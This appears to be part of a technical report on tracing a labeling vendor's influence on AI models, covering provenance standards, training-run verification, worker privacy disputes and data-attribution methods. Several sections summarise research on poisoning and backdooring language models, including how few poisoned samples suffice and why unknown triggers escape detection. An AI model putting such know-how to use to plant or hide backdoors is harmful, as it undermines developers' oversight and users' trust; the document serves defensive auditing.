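The *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) from the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of companies, cover a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage. Each dataset gets a unique identifier. A dataset's lineage consists of pointers to the metadata of the data that went into it, according to CMSWire. If V mixed S's labels into a larger delivery, S would appear in the lineage only if S's batch already had its own metadata.

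The standards body OASIS (2025) announced a committee to develop these into formal technical standards. OASIS (2026) then asked experts to comment on a first draft dated May 7. According to OASIS, the committee's plans include tags for databases, tables and columns. In a typical table of preferences, however, each label is a row. A tag on the column of preferred answers could show that the column came from V, but it wouldn't identify the rows that came from S.

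W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, is more flexible. It can describe things, activities and the agents responsible for them, including when one agent acts on behalf of another, so a developer can record that a worker produced a label on behalf of S, which was acting on behalf of V. The standard can express nearly everything in the lineage record above, for a single label as easily as for a dataset, but the user must decide what to record.

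| Scheme | Usual unit | Information about labelers | Link to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Anything, including one label | Worker, firm and whom each acted for | An activity that used the data |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Dataset | Source and generation method | None among the listed items |
| SPDX 3 dataset profile | Dataset | Supplier, description of collection and preparation | A "trained on" relation between model and dataset |
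| CycloneDX for machine learning | Model or dataset | The dataset's owners, stewards and custodians | Datasets listed in the model's description |
| Croissant | Dataset, with its files and fields | Annotation platform, protocol and demographics, through an extension | No dedicated field |
| NSA guidance | Dataset and each revision | Signature of whoever made the revision | Check of the database before each run |

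SPDX and CycloneDX come from software security, where a list of components is often enough to find every product that contains a faulty library. For AI, such a list could show that RM-7 trained on PREF-12, but not which parts of PREF-12 came from S. A developer can work around this with existing tools by treating each batch from each firm as a separate dataset with its own identifier and hash. The resulting lineage record is coarse, and once someone merges or rewrites the batches, the developer needs records for individual labels.

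### Verifying which data a training run used

Records of training runs can also be wrong. An engineer may resume a run with a different file, or a filter may drop some rows after the software has logged them. The developer can catch most such mistakes by having the training code hash each batch as it reads it. These hashes are weaker evidence for an outsider, such as a regulator or customer checking that a retrained model did not use S's labels, because the developer controls the code.

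A verifier can check the list of training data by replaying parts of the run. The verifier picks a short stretch of training at random, starts from the checkpoint at its beginning, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the list is false for a share f of the stretches, the probability that k random replays find no false stretch is (1 − f)ᵏ, assuming that replaying a false stretch always exposes it. If f is 5%, 60 replays have about a 4.6% chance of finding none.

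Labels scattered throughout the training data would be harder to conceal. S's labels make up 1.5% of the set, so about 98% of random batches of 256 labels would contain at least one. A developer that secretly kept them would have to falsify the list for almost every batch, and a handful of replays would probably expose the deception.

When a verifier replays part of a training run, the results may not match the original exactly, because different processors round numbers slightly differently and the discrepancies grow with every step. The verifier therefore has to replay short stretches and allow some tolerance, and the effect of a few altered labels might fall within that tolerance. In reinforcement learning, the verifier also needs the answers that the model generated during the run. In all cases, the verifier needs access to the training data and the model, which developers are reluctant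 to share.

Secure hardware could reduce the need to share training data. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which several contributors train a model together without revealing their data to one another. Each contributor encrypts its data and sends it to an enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the server's owner should not be able to read or alter. The design lets contributors verify the enclave's code before they release their keys, although the prototype skipped this step because of a licensing issue. The enclave rejects data that doesn't authenticate with a registered contributor's key. After training, the system stores a fingerprint of every example and links it to the contributor. When the model makes a mistake, users can search these fingerprints for the examples responsible.

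Gu and colleagues reported that the system accurately identified poisoned and mislabeled examples from a published attack. But they worked with image classifiers, and the enclaves had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, so they ran only the network's first layers inside them. Nvidia has since built similar protection into data-center GPUs. This makes the approach more plausible for language models, but it doesn't show that the fingerprints would work as well for them.

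The design can also produce accurate records of bad data. Gu and colleagues considered attackers who take over an honest contributor's machine and submit poisoned examples through its legitimate channel. Those examples pass authentication, as labels from a compromised S would. Gu and colleagues also assumed that contributors would hand over their original data if an investigation required it. But a vendor with something to hide might refuse, and one in liquidation might no longer have the data.

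### Worker privacy and the noyb complaints

The worker's identity is among the least reliable fields in the record. Vendors try to make it more reliable by watching workers more closely, which has led to a legal dispute in Europe. On October 27, 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. Each complaint concerns an individual worker on Outlier.

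*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes complaints that advertising and analytics trackers allegedly run on workers' devices, that the verification firm Persona repeatedly subjects workers to biometric identity checks, and that Scale allegedly never answered workers' requests for their own data. According to *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026), the French complaint alleges that one analytics tool, Fullstory, logged cursor activity and keyboard input.

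Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate." It said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it needs the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. The regulators had not ruled on the complaints as of early November. Consent is a complicated defense for at least part of the monitoring, because Scale's August 2026 notice on screen monitoring relies on the company's "legitimate interests" and explicitly not on consent under the GDPR, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*. Workers can refuse, but then they can't do paid sessions on projects that require monitoring.

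Meridial's *Privacy Policy* allows the platform to record a worker's full screen during tasks and to use the camera to verify the worker's identity and presence, including through eye tracking.

The account trade that AlgorithmWatch found gives vendors a legitimate reason to check who is working. But some of the disputed data would do little to help investigate a compromised firm. A LinkedIn or Facebook tracker adds nothing useful to a lineage record. A face check helps establish that the account holder was present at that moment, but they may be gone an hour later. Screen images might reveal that someone else was operating the account, and Scale takes one about every minute on monitored projects. However, Popular AI reported that Scale ordinarily deletes these images after seven days and may keep video for 90, with exceptions such as images it selects for an investigation. Mercor took almost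 three months to close its investigation, so this evidence would often be gone by the time a developer looked for it. At that point, the developer needs much less intrusive data: a pseudonym, an employer, an account and a time for each label.

Escrow could keep the names behind the pseudonyms from the developer. Whoever checks a worker's identity would assign a random token and give the list matching tokens to names to an independent custodian. A hash of the worker's email address would be a poor substitute for the random token, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for matches. The developer would receive only each worker's token and employer, which is enough to run the query. If the developer later suspected that one person had worked under two tokens, or for both S and another vendor, the custodian could confirm or deny it without disclosing a name. The custodian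 would release names only on agreed grounds, such as a criminal investigation.

Escrow would solve part of the problem. The list would survive the collapse of a vendor such as Sama, and a thief who broke into the developer's systems wouldn't find workers' names in the lineage records. But the custodian would become a target, and detailed records of someone's hours and writing could still identify them. Escrow also wouldn't reveal who was using a rented account, since the custodian would hold the name of the person who lent their ID. And it wouldn't settle the noyb complaints, which are largely about what Scale collects while people work and whom it shares the data with.

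Workers would keep their rights under the GDPR, because pseudonymous data remains personal data for anyone who can connect it to a person. Those rights include access and, with exceptions, erasure. An append-only log makes erasure awkward, and the NSA guidance acknowledges that a developer may need to delete old material. As a compromise, the developer can log only hashes and store the labels, the worker tokens and the random numbers elsewhere, where they can be deleted on request. The remaining hash would no longer identify anyone, but the developer could no longer prove what the label was or who wrote it.

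The retention period would also be contentious. Scale AI keeps verification data for up to two years after a worker's last interaction with its services, but a model, or the synthetic data it generated, may stay in use for longer. The custodian would need a legal basis for keeping the list of names that long.

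## Estimating how much a vendor's labels changed the model

The lineage records give the developer a list of labels, but many labels on the list may have changed nothing that anyone would notice. To choose a remedy, the developer needs to know what the batch did to the model. The influence of a group of labels G on a behavior B is

influence(G, B) = B(model trained with G) − B(model trained without G),

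averaged over the randomness of training. B can be any number that describes what the model does. For S's tax comparisons, it might be the share of 500 test questions on which the model recommends an illegal deduction. If that share is 4% in the released model and would have been 1% without S, the influence is three percentage points.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that any such estimate depends on three choices: the behavior, the change to the data, and the training process that turns the changed data into a new model. Estimates based on different choices can disagree without either being wrong. For example, deleting S's labels can give a different answer from replacing them with honest ones. On a simple classifier of clothing images, where they could calculate the effects exactly, Li and colleagues found that ranking items by the effect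 of deleting them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A vendor that wants to keep its contract might be tempted to do this, as might a developer that wants to avoid retraining. It would be sensible to write down the behavior, the change and the method before calculating anything.

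### Training with and without the batch

The direct test is to train both models and compare them. The developer has to train each more than once, because two runs on identical data also differ. Suppose B varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With three runs of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a three-point influence would stand out but a one-point influence would not. As a control, the developer can instead remove a random 6,000 labels from other firms, to check whether the model changes simply because it has less data.

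At full scale, this test takes at least as much compute as retraining, and by the end the developer already has a model without S's labels. The test makes more sense on a smaller proxy model, or on one stage of training if S's labels were used only in that stage. In other cases, the developer needs an estimate that doesn't require new training runs.

### The influence-function estimate

Suppose training minimizes the average loss over n items and ends with parameters θ. For each item i, let gᵢ be the gradient of its loss at θ, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Now add a small extra weight ε to every loss in G. At the new minimum the gradients must again sum to zero, so the shift in the parameters, Δθ, satisfies approximately

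H Δθ + ε Σ gᵢ = 0, with the sum over G.

Removing G corresponds to ε = −1/n, which gives

θ(without G) − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ.

Without G, the parameters drift in directions that raise the loss on G's labels, because those labels no longer hold it down. H⁻¹ turns that push into a distance. The drift is large where the training data constrain the model loosely and small where they constrain it tightly. Multiplying by the gradient of B then gives the change in behavior:

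B(without G) − B(with G) ≈ (1/n) ∇B(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ.

This is the influence with its sign reversed. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula makes two linear approximations, one for how the parameters respond to the change in weights and one for how B responds to the parameters. The formula also assumes that H has an inverse, an assumption that often fails for neural networks. Researchers usually substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix, a relative of H with no negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal.

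For a preference label, the loss is −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where w is the recorded winner and l the loser. Its gradient is

−σ(r(l) − r(w)) × [∇r(w) − ∇r(l)].

If the reward model scores the right answer 2 points above the wrong one, a correct label has a gradient weight of σ(−2), or about 0.12. A flipped label has a weight of σ(2), or about 0.88, which is about seven times as large. The ratio is e raised to the score margin, so at a margin of 4 it would be about 55.

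The weights also depend on when the developer measures them. If S's flipped labels worked, the finished reward model may score the wrong answer 2 points higher than the right one. Each flipped label then has a weight of only 0.12, because the model already fits it. Using gradients from the finished model alone can therefore make successful tampering look harmless, although dividing by the curvature may correct some of this error.

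### Estimators for large models

H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) groups the methods that avoid storing the full matrix into four types: approximating H, compressing the gradients, following the training run, and retraining on random subsets of the training data.

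EK-FAC approximates H separately for each layer. It builds each layer's block of H from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale along each direction. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, whereas the two small matrices have about 17 million each.

TRAK compresses each gradient by projecting it onto a few thousand random directions, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It then calculates influence in that smaller space.

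TracIn follows the training run and doesn't use H at all. At each saved checkpoint t, with learning rate ηₜ, it estimates how much a training step on item z changed B, and it adds up these changes:

−Σ ηₜ ∇B(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ).

Because the sum includes early checkpoints, it can register a flipped label's pull from before the model had learned it.

Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) avoids most of these approximations. It calculates the influence function exactly by differentiating through the whole training run, working backward from the finished model. The result, called a metagradient, gives the effect on B of slightly changing each item's weight. As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains, one metagradient can predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, and these predictions have closely matched the effects of actually removing it. A developer could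 use the same metagradient for S's 6,000 labels, V's 60,000 and any number of random controls. Each new behavior needs another metagradient, and the sketched version is meant to reduce this extra computation.

MAGIC also holds the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so it estimates what would have happened to this particular model rather than to an average retrained model. That is probably what a developer with a deployed model wants. But the method requires the training process to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the estimates depends on the training recipe, so a developer can't assume they are valid for a run designed without attribution in mind.

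*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) starts from a single worrying output. It trains one copy of the model toward that output and another away from it, then ranks the training items by how much the loss on each one changes.

Each of these rankings is a prediction that can be tested by removing the top-ranked items and retraining the model. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) does this for language models that have learned planted falsehoods, such as that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. Removing the ten highest-ranked items for each falsehood reduced false answers more when attribution methods chose the items than when simpler baselines did.

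Reinforcement learning is harder to cover, because a calculation on the reward model doesn't extend to the main model. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls this phase a critical gap in attribution research. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior in Qwen2.5-1.5B through reinforcement learning and tried to find the training attempts responsible. Ranking training steps by gradient size, with no reference to the behavior, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. This matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs, so much of the apparent attribution probably came from favoring large updates. One targeted signal held up in all three runs, but it used the trigger, which a developer may not know.

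At this stage, a developer can still cheaply retrain the reward model without S's preferences and have both versions score the answers from the original reinforcement learning run. If the two versions rank nearly all the answers in the same order, S's preferences probably had little effect on those answers through the reward model. Otherwise, the answers whose order changed indicate which behaviors to test in the main model.

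### Why adding up single labels can fail for a batch

The influence formula adds up the labels' separate effects, which can badly understate the combined effect of a batch of similar labels. Suppose a model learns a single number θ for tax questions, equal to the average of 7,500 labels. S supplied 6,000 of these, all equal to 1, and other firms supplied 1,500, all equal to 0. Training gives θ = 0.8, and removing S's labels would lower it to 0.

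With the loss ½(θ − z)², each of S's labels has gradient 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts a shift of

6,000 × (−0.2) / 7,500 = −0.16,

a fifth of the true shift of −0.8. It measures what each label contributes while the other 5,999 are still there, and it keeps the old curvature even though S supplied 80% of the data behind it. If the same 6,000 labels had been part of 400,000 on the same subject, the estimate would be only 1.5% too small. A vendor's batch is often closer to the first case, because customers order labels on particular subjects and the workers follow the same guidelines.

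A Newton step corrects the estimate in this example by recalculating the curvature without G. The remaining curvature is 0.2, so the estimate becomes −0.16 / 0.2 = −0.8. Researchers who compare thousands of groups tend to avoid this method because each group needs its own inverse Hessian, but a developer with one suspect vendor needs to compute only one more.

The best-known test of group estimates had more encouraging results than the example. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They chose groups of similar items to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. The estimates usually understated the effect, sometimes by a lot, but ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 (where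 1 is a perfect match). Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign, so the good rankings depend on properties of real datasets and aren't guaranteed.

They then grouped a language dataset by the crowdworker who had written each example, which is close to the vendor problem. The estimates again agreed fairly well with retraining, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence, and workers who improved the model on one genre of text made it worse on others. In another dataset, where automatic rules supplied the labels, a rule's influence rose with the number of items it labeled but not with its accuracy. Neither the number of labels nor their accuracy can therefore safely replace an influence estimate. All these models were far simpler than a language model, so it's unclear how well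 the correlations would hold for one.

Later corrections address only part of the problem. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) found that the standard estimate is too small even for logistic regression when the model has about as many parameters as training items, or more. The paper's method enlarges each item's estimate to account for the curvature lost when that item is removed. In their tests this was much more accurate, including for a single mislabeled image planted in the training data. It would barely help in the tax example, where no single label matters much and the curvature disappears only when the whole batch is removed. The method's theoretical guarantee accordingly assumes that different items affect the model in mostly unrelated ways.

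Heo and colleagues add a term to the standard estimate for interactions between pairs of items. If all the labels push in the same direction, doubling the batch doubles the standard estimate but quadruples this term. In six tests, the estimate with the added term tracked retraining better than the standard estimate did, though the largest model tested was a small image network. The term corrects for how B responds to a shift in the parameters, so any error in estimating the shift remains.

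*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a summed group score near zero may mean that every item had little effect, or that large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. If most of S's workers were honest and one was a saboteur, the good labels could offset the bad ones on a broad measure of quality. The paper's method splits a group into clusters whose contributions add up to the original estimate. A developer could do something similar by reporting a separate score for each of S's workers, reviewers and projects.

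### Finding biased labels in human feedback

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested these methods on the kind of label that vendors sell. They took 15,000 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favor sycophantic answers in another. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B with the altered data, then scored each label by its estimated effect on the loss over a separate validation set of pairs chosen to be free of the bias. Compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes made this practical.

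| | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flipped label outscores an unflipped one | 80.0% | 71.1% |
| Same, for the best score-based alternative | 61.6% | 58.5% |
| Average precision | 0.237 | 0.121 |
| Unflipped labels wrongly flagged when catching 80% of flipped ones | 33.6% | 51.1% |

The method also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false-alarm rate, but it is still too imprecise to use on its own. In the length experiment, catching 80% of the 984 flipped labels would mean flagging about 5,500 labels, of which only one in seven was flipped. For sycophancy, only about one in 16 flagged labels would be flipped. The scores are better for deciding which labels a reviewer should read first. When people checked the 100 most suspicious labels in the original, untampered dataset, they judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random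 sample.

The result depended heavily on the validation set. As few as 50 suitable pairs were enough, but a set drawn from a different dataset reduced the 80% in the first row to 62%, about as low as the alternatives. A developer can build a suitable set if it suspects S of favoring one kind of answer, but it has little basis for choosing the pairs if it doesn't know what S was trying to do.

Min and colleagues also reversed the labels with the worst scores and retrained. When they reversed one and a half times as many labels as they had originally flipped, the reward model's accuracy on the concise validation set rose from 50% to 64%, higher than the 59% it reached when trained on the untouched data. They suggest that this also corrected biases already in the original dataset. But accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better fell from 45% to 38%. The procedure seems to have moved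 the model toward the preferences in the validation set, which is different from restoring the model that honest labels would have produced.

Other studies suggest that results depend on the method as well as the data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that plain gradient similarity, which leaves out H, is better at finding helpful preference labels but may be worse at finding harmful ones. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found over 90% of mislabeled handwritten digits with less than 1% false alarms, but separated good labels from bad ones much less clearly on chest X-rays.

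### Attributing a behavior to whole sources of data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, is the closest public equivalent to measuring a vendor's influence on a language model. It studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model that became more willing to comply with certain harmful requests during DPO. Nobody had planted this behavior, which appeared when a request also included an instruction about format, such as a word limit.

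One study measured the difference between a model's internal activations on a compliant answer and on a refusal, averaged over 150 prompts. The researchers then calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of 378,000 training pairs and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that average. Finally, they changed the training data and reran DPO from the pre-DPO checkpoint.

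| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the winner and loser in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data of the four worst of 20 sources | 84% |

The 20 sources were AI models that had written the answers. Removing the worst four did not lower the model's mathematics score. These results are good evidence that researchers can measure how whole sources influence a language model, and that a few sources can account for most of a behavior, though the sources were not human vendors and the researchers knew which behavior to look for. Once they had built the probe, their ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having another model judge the pairs. The two more expensive methods worked better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

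Such probes have some theoretical support. FAR.AI's 2026 study *Concept Influence* showed that simple probe methods approximate a version of the influence function and run over 20 times faster than gradient-based methods. The probe methods remain competitive when the training data and test prompts are similar.

The effects of preference training can sometimes be predicted from the data alone. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO would change the values that Olmo-3-7B expressed, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. Goodfire reports that DPO on Dolci, a carefully assembled set of about 260,000 preference pairs, made models less robust to some harmful requests. A harmful change in behavior after training on S's labels is therefore not in itself evidence of tampering.

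This research was possible because Ai2, the institute that makes OLMo, publishes its preference data, training recipes and intermediate checkpoints. A developer investigating its own model should have the same materials if it kept them.

### Whether 1.5% of the labels can matter

If S's work was merely careless, it is reasonable to conclude that the 1.5% of labels it supplied had little influence. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped winners and losers in preference data and measured the average gap between the reward model's scores for better and worse answers. The gap halved when 16% of pairs were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were swapped for one with 2 billion. Random errors in 1.5% of pairs would hardly change the gap.

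The argument fails for deliberate tampering. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred such documents were not enough to create this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

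The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning, whose data is closer to what vendors supply. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly.

A plausible explanation is that clean data rarely contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct how the model responds to the trigger. As in the tax example, but to a more extreme degree, the compromised firm supplies a tiny share of all the data but nearly all the data on the one thing it wants to change.

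S's 6,000 labels are 24 times the 250 documents, and even the 1,200 that the developer can't identify are almost five times as many. The comparison is loose, because Souly and colleagues tested pretraining documents, not preference labels. They also tested fairly simple behaviors, and further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. The chance that post-training might remove a backdoor is less reassuring here, because vendors' labels mostly enter during post-training, when less training remains to weaken one.

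These results also affect how a developer should build a proxy. If the developer trains a small model on a fortieth of the data, S's share is still 1.5%, but only 150 of its labels remain, so a backdoor that works in the full model could fail to appear in the proxy. Including all 6,000 of S's labels avoids this but makes S's share much larger, which exaggerates the effect of ordinary errors. The developer would do better to train two proxies, one that preserves the number of S's labels and one that preserves their share.

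### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

Every estimate so far requires the developer to choose a behavior to measure, and a poor choice can hide even a backdoor the investigator knows about. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. The backdoor worked 80.9% of the time, while accuracy on the control questions stayed at about 94%. They tried to find the planted examples with several estimators and several measures of behavior. The table gives the average precision; random guessing scored 0.105.

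| Estimator | Loss on the whole response | Loss on the explanation only | Score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 |
| LESS, another gradient method | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 |

TracIn found most of the planted examples when it used the right measure, and removing the top-ranked 10% of the data then cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5%. It did no better than guessing when it used the loss on the explanation. The other two methods were weak with every measure.

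If the developer doesn't know the trigger, it will measure B on ordinary prompts. A well-made backdoor leaves the model's answers to those prompts unchanged, so the true influence of S's labels on B is close to zero. A better estimator can't solve this, because even a perfect one, or an actual retrain followed by the same test, would give a result near zero.

Self-influence estimates how much each label affects the model's loss on that same label, so it doesn't require choosing a behavior to examine. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) randomly corrupted 10% of the labels for video reward models, and self-influence ranked a corrupted label above a sound one more than 95% of the time. Correct but difficult labels can also score high. Coordinated tampering would probably be harder to find than random errors, because when hundreds of labels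 teach the same trigger, the model depends little on any one of them.

Xiao and Aranguri tried to discover behaviors without specifying them first. They measured how the model's responses to random prompts changed during DPO, compared those changes with the differences between preferred and rejected answers in random training pairs, and looked for clusters. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. The researchers don't claim that the method would have identified the specific behavior they had traced. If none of the prompts contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor won't change the responses or produce a cluster.

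## Tracing bad behavior back to its source when records fail

Suppose a user reports that the model recommends an illegal deduction whenever a prompt mentions a certain tax form. The developer has 400,000 labels and doesn't suspect any particular firm. Traceback works from the bad output back to the labels or contributor that caused it, whereas an influence estimate starts with a suspect's labels and estimates their effect on a behavior.

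With traceback, the developer doesn't have to guess which behavior to measure. If the model has a backdoor, the reported prompt probably contains the trigger. But the search is much larger, because bad labels usually work as a group. Removing any one changes little, and n labels form 2ⁿ possible groups. It's also possible that bad labels didn't cause the behavior, since models make mistakes for ordinary reasons too.

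### Ruling out innocent data

Researchers developed most traceback methods for image classifiers. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) search by elimination in *Poison Forensics*. For each training item, they calculate which way the last layer's parameters would move if the model had to "forget" the item by giving every category the same probability. Items that taught the model similar things tend to produce similar movements, so a clustering algorithm can sort the training data into two groups.

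The investigator then fine-tunes a copy of the model to forget one group while keeping its answers on everything else, and runs the misclassified input again. If the model is still at least as confident in its error, the investigator rules that group out as the cause, splits the remaining items, and repeats the process until no more can be ruled out. A low loss on the wrong answer means the model is confident in its error. In one test, that loss started at 0.09. Forgetting an unpoisoned group lowered it to 0.02, and forgetting the poisoned group raised it to 6.91.

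Across six attacks on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the items the method identified were poisoned (its precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned items (its recall). A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics card. A standard influence function scored below 69% on both measures for a small image model, and it had not finished after 15 days on four cards for a larger one.

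These results are impressive, but none of the models was a language model. The image backdoor tests also poisoned 10% of the training data by default, while S's labels make up only 1.5% of the training set in the invented example. The method traces the cause of one observed error, so it could miss a second, unrelated attack on the same model.

### Comparing gradients

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that several influence estimators underrate items that the model has already learned, as can happen with flipped preferences. They correct this by dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. With this change, the TracIn score of a training item z for an error e becomes

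Σ ηₜ cos(∇ℓ(z, θₜ), ∇ℓ(e, θₜ)),

where the cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. The loss on e treats the model's wrong answer as correct, so a high score means that training on z pushed the model toward the error. The investigator removes the items with unusually high scores, retrains, and repeats until the error disappears.

| Attack | Poisoned items removed | Clean items removed |
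|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a speech recognizer | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Poisoned text in a sentiment classifier | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The text test is the closest to the case of a vendor supplying labels. It used RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, to classify film reviews. Only 50 of about 67,000 training items were poisoned, and the method removed nearly all 50, along with about 13 clean items.

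The scores can also help identify which outputs resulted from an attack. An attacked input tends to have unusually many training items with very high scores, compared with the mostly weak scores of an ordinary input. Hammoudeh and Lowd caution that the method may fail when the poisoned items are very few, make up a large share of the data, or look no more influential than clean ones.

### Scoring whole contributors

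A developer can combine these scores by contributor to find the responsible firm. A plain average would hide a few bad labels among thousands of good ones, so in *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) average only each contributor's highest scores, such as the top 32. They tested ten attacks on images, malware and film reviews. Most tests had ten contributors, one to four of them malicious, and a further set with 20 gave similar results. They set the threshold for accusing a contributor so that ordinary errors would lead to an accusation only about 0.1% of the time.

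The table gives the share of malicious contributors that the method caught in the main image tests.

| Attack | One malicious contributor | Four malicious contributors |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets: a visible trigger with wrong labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation: wrong labels for one kind of image | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew: subtly altered images with correct labels | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent: a backdoor with correct labels | 35.3% | 0.2% |

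The method often missed the last two attacks, which most resemble sabotage that passes review. But in every Witches' Brew test, the contributor with the highest score was malicious, even when no score was high enough to accuse anyone. Ranking contributors by score would therefore help a developer decide whom to audit first, but a high rank isn't a sufficient reason to end a contract.

Rose and colleagues also explain why testing a model with and without each contributor can fail. If two firms teach the same bad behavior, removing one firm's labels leaves the other's to sustain it, so both firms appear innocent. At a fixed checkpoint, a gradient score doesn't depend on whether someone else supplied a copy of the same item. In a film-review test with a backdoor triggered by writing style, their method caught 81% of malicious contributors, while one based on unlearning caught 5%.

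UTrace requires a lot of computation because it uses cryptography to keep contributors' data secret from one another. Preparation took 374 hours in the less strict security setting and 1,372 in the stricter one. Each search then took less than four minutes on a local network. A developer that can read its own labels doesn't need this protection, but it could still save compressed gradients during training, as UTrace does. It would then be able to run a search even after a vendor has deleted its data or closed.

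*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a setting in which contributors train on their own data and share only the resulting model updates. The method also starts from one misclassified input, and Jia and colleagues tested it on five benchmark datasets.

### Changing the evidence to reduce false alarms

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) calculates every training item's influence on a misclassified image. It then blurs, rotates or recolors the image, gives it a random label, and calculates the influence again. The changes break the connection between the trigger and the wrong answer, so the influence of poisoned items falls consistently, a pattern clean items don't show. The method flags items whose influence falls sharply under nearly all the changes.

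In six tests on small image classifiers, retraining without the flagged items reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% every time. The next best methods did so in three. But only 2% to 37% of the flagged items were poisoned. In one test, the method found all 500 poisoned images but also flagged more than 3,200 clean ones. A developer may accept so many false positives when deciding what to leave out of the next training run, but it would be unfair to judge workers on such evidence.

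The method sometimes needed to find only a small fraction of the poisoned items. For one Witches' Brew attack, it found 19% of them, and removing these eliminated the attack, whereas removing the other 81% had no effect. A cleanup can therefore succeed even when the identified fraction α is low, if the developer finds the items that cause the attack. A developer can't count on this, though, because stopping a different attack required removing nearly all the poisoned images.

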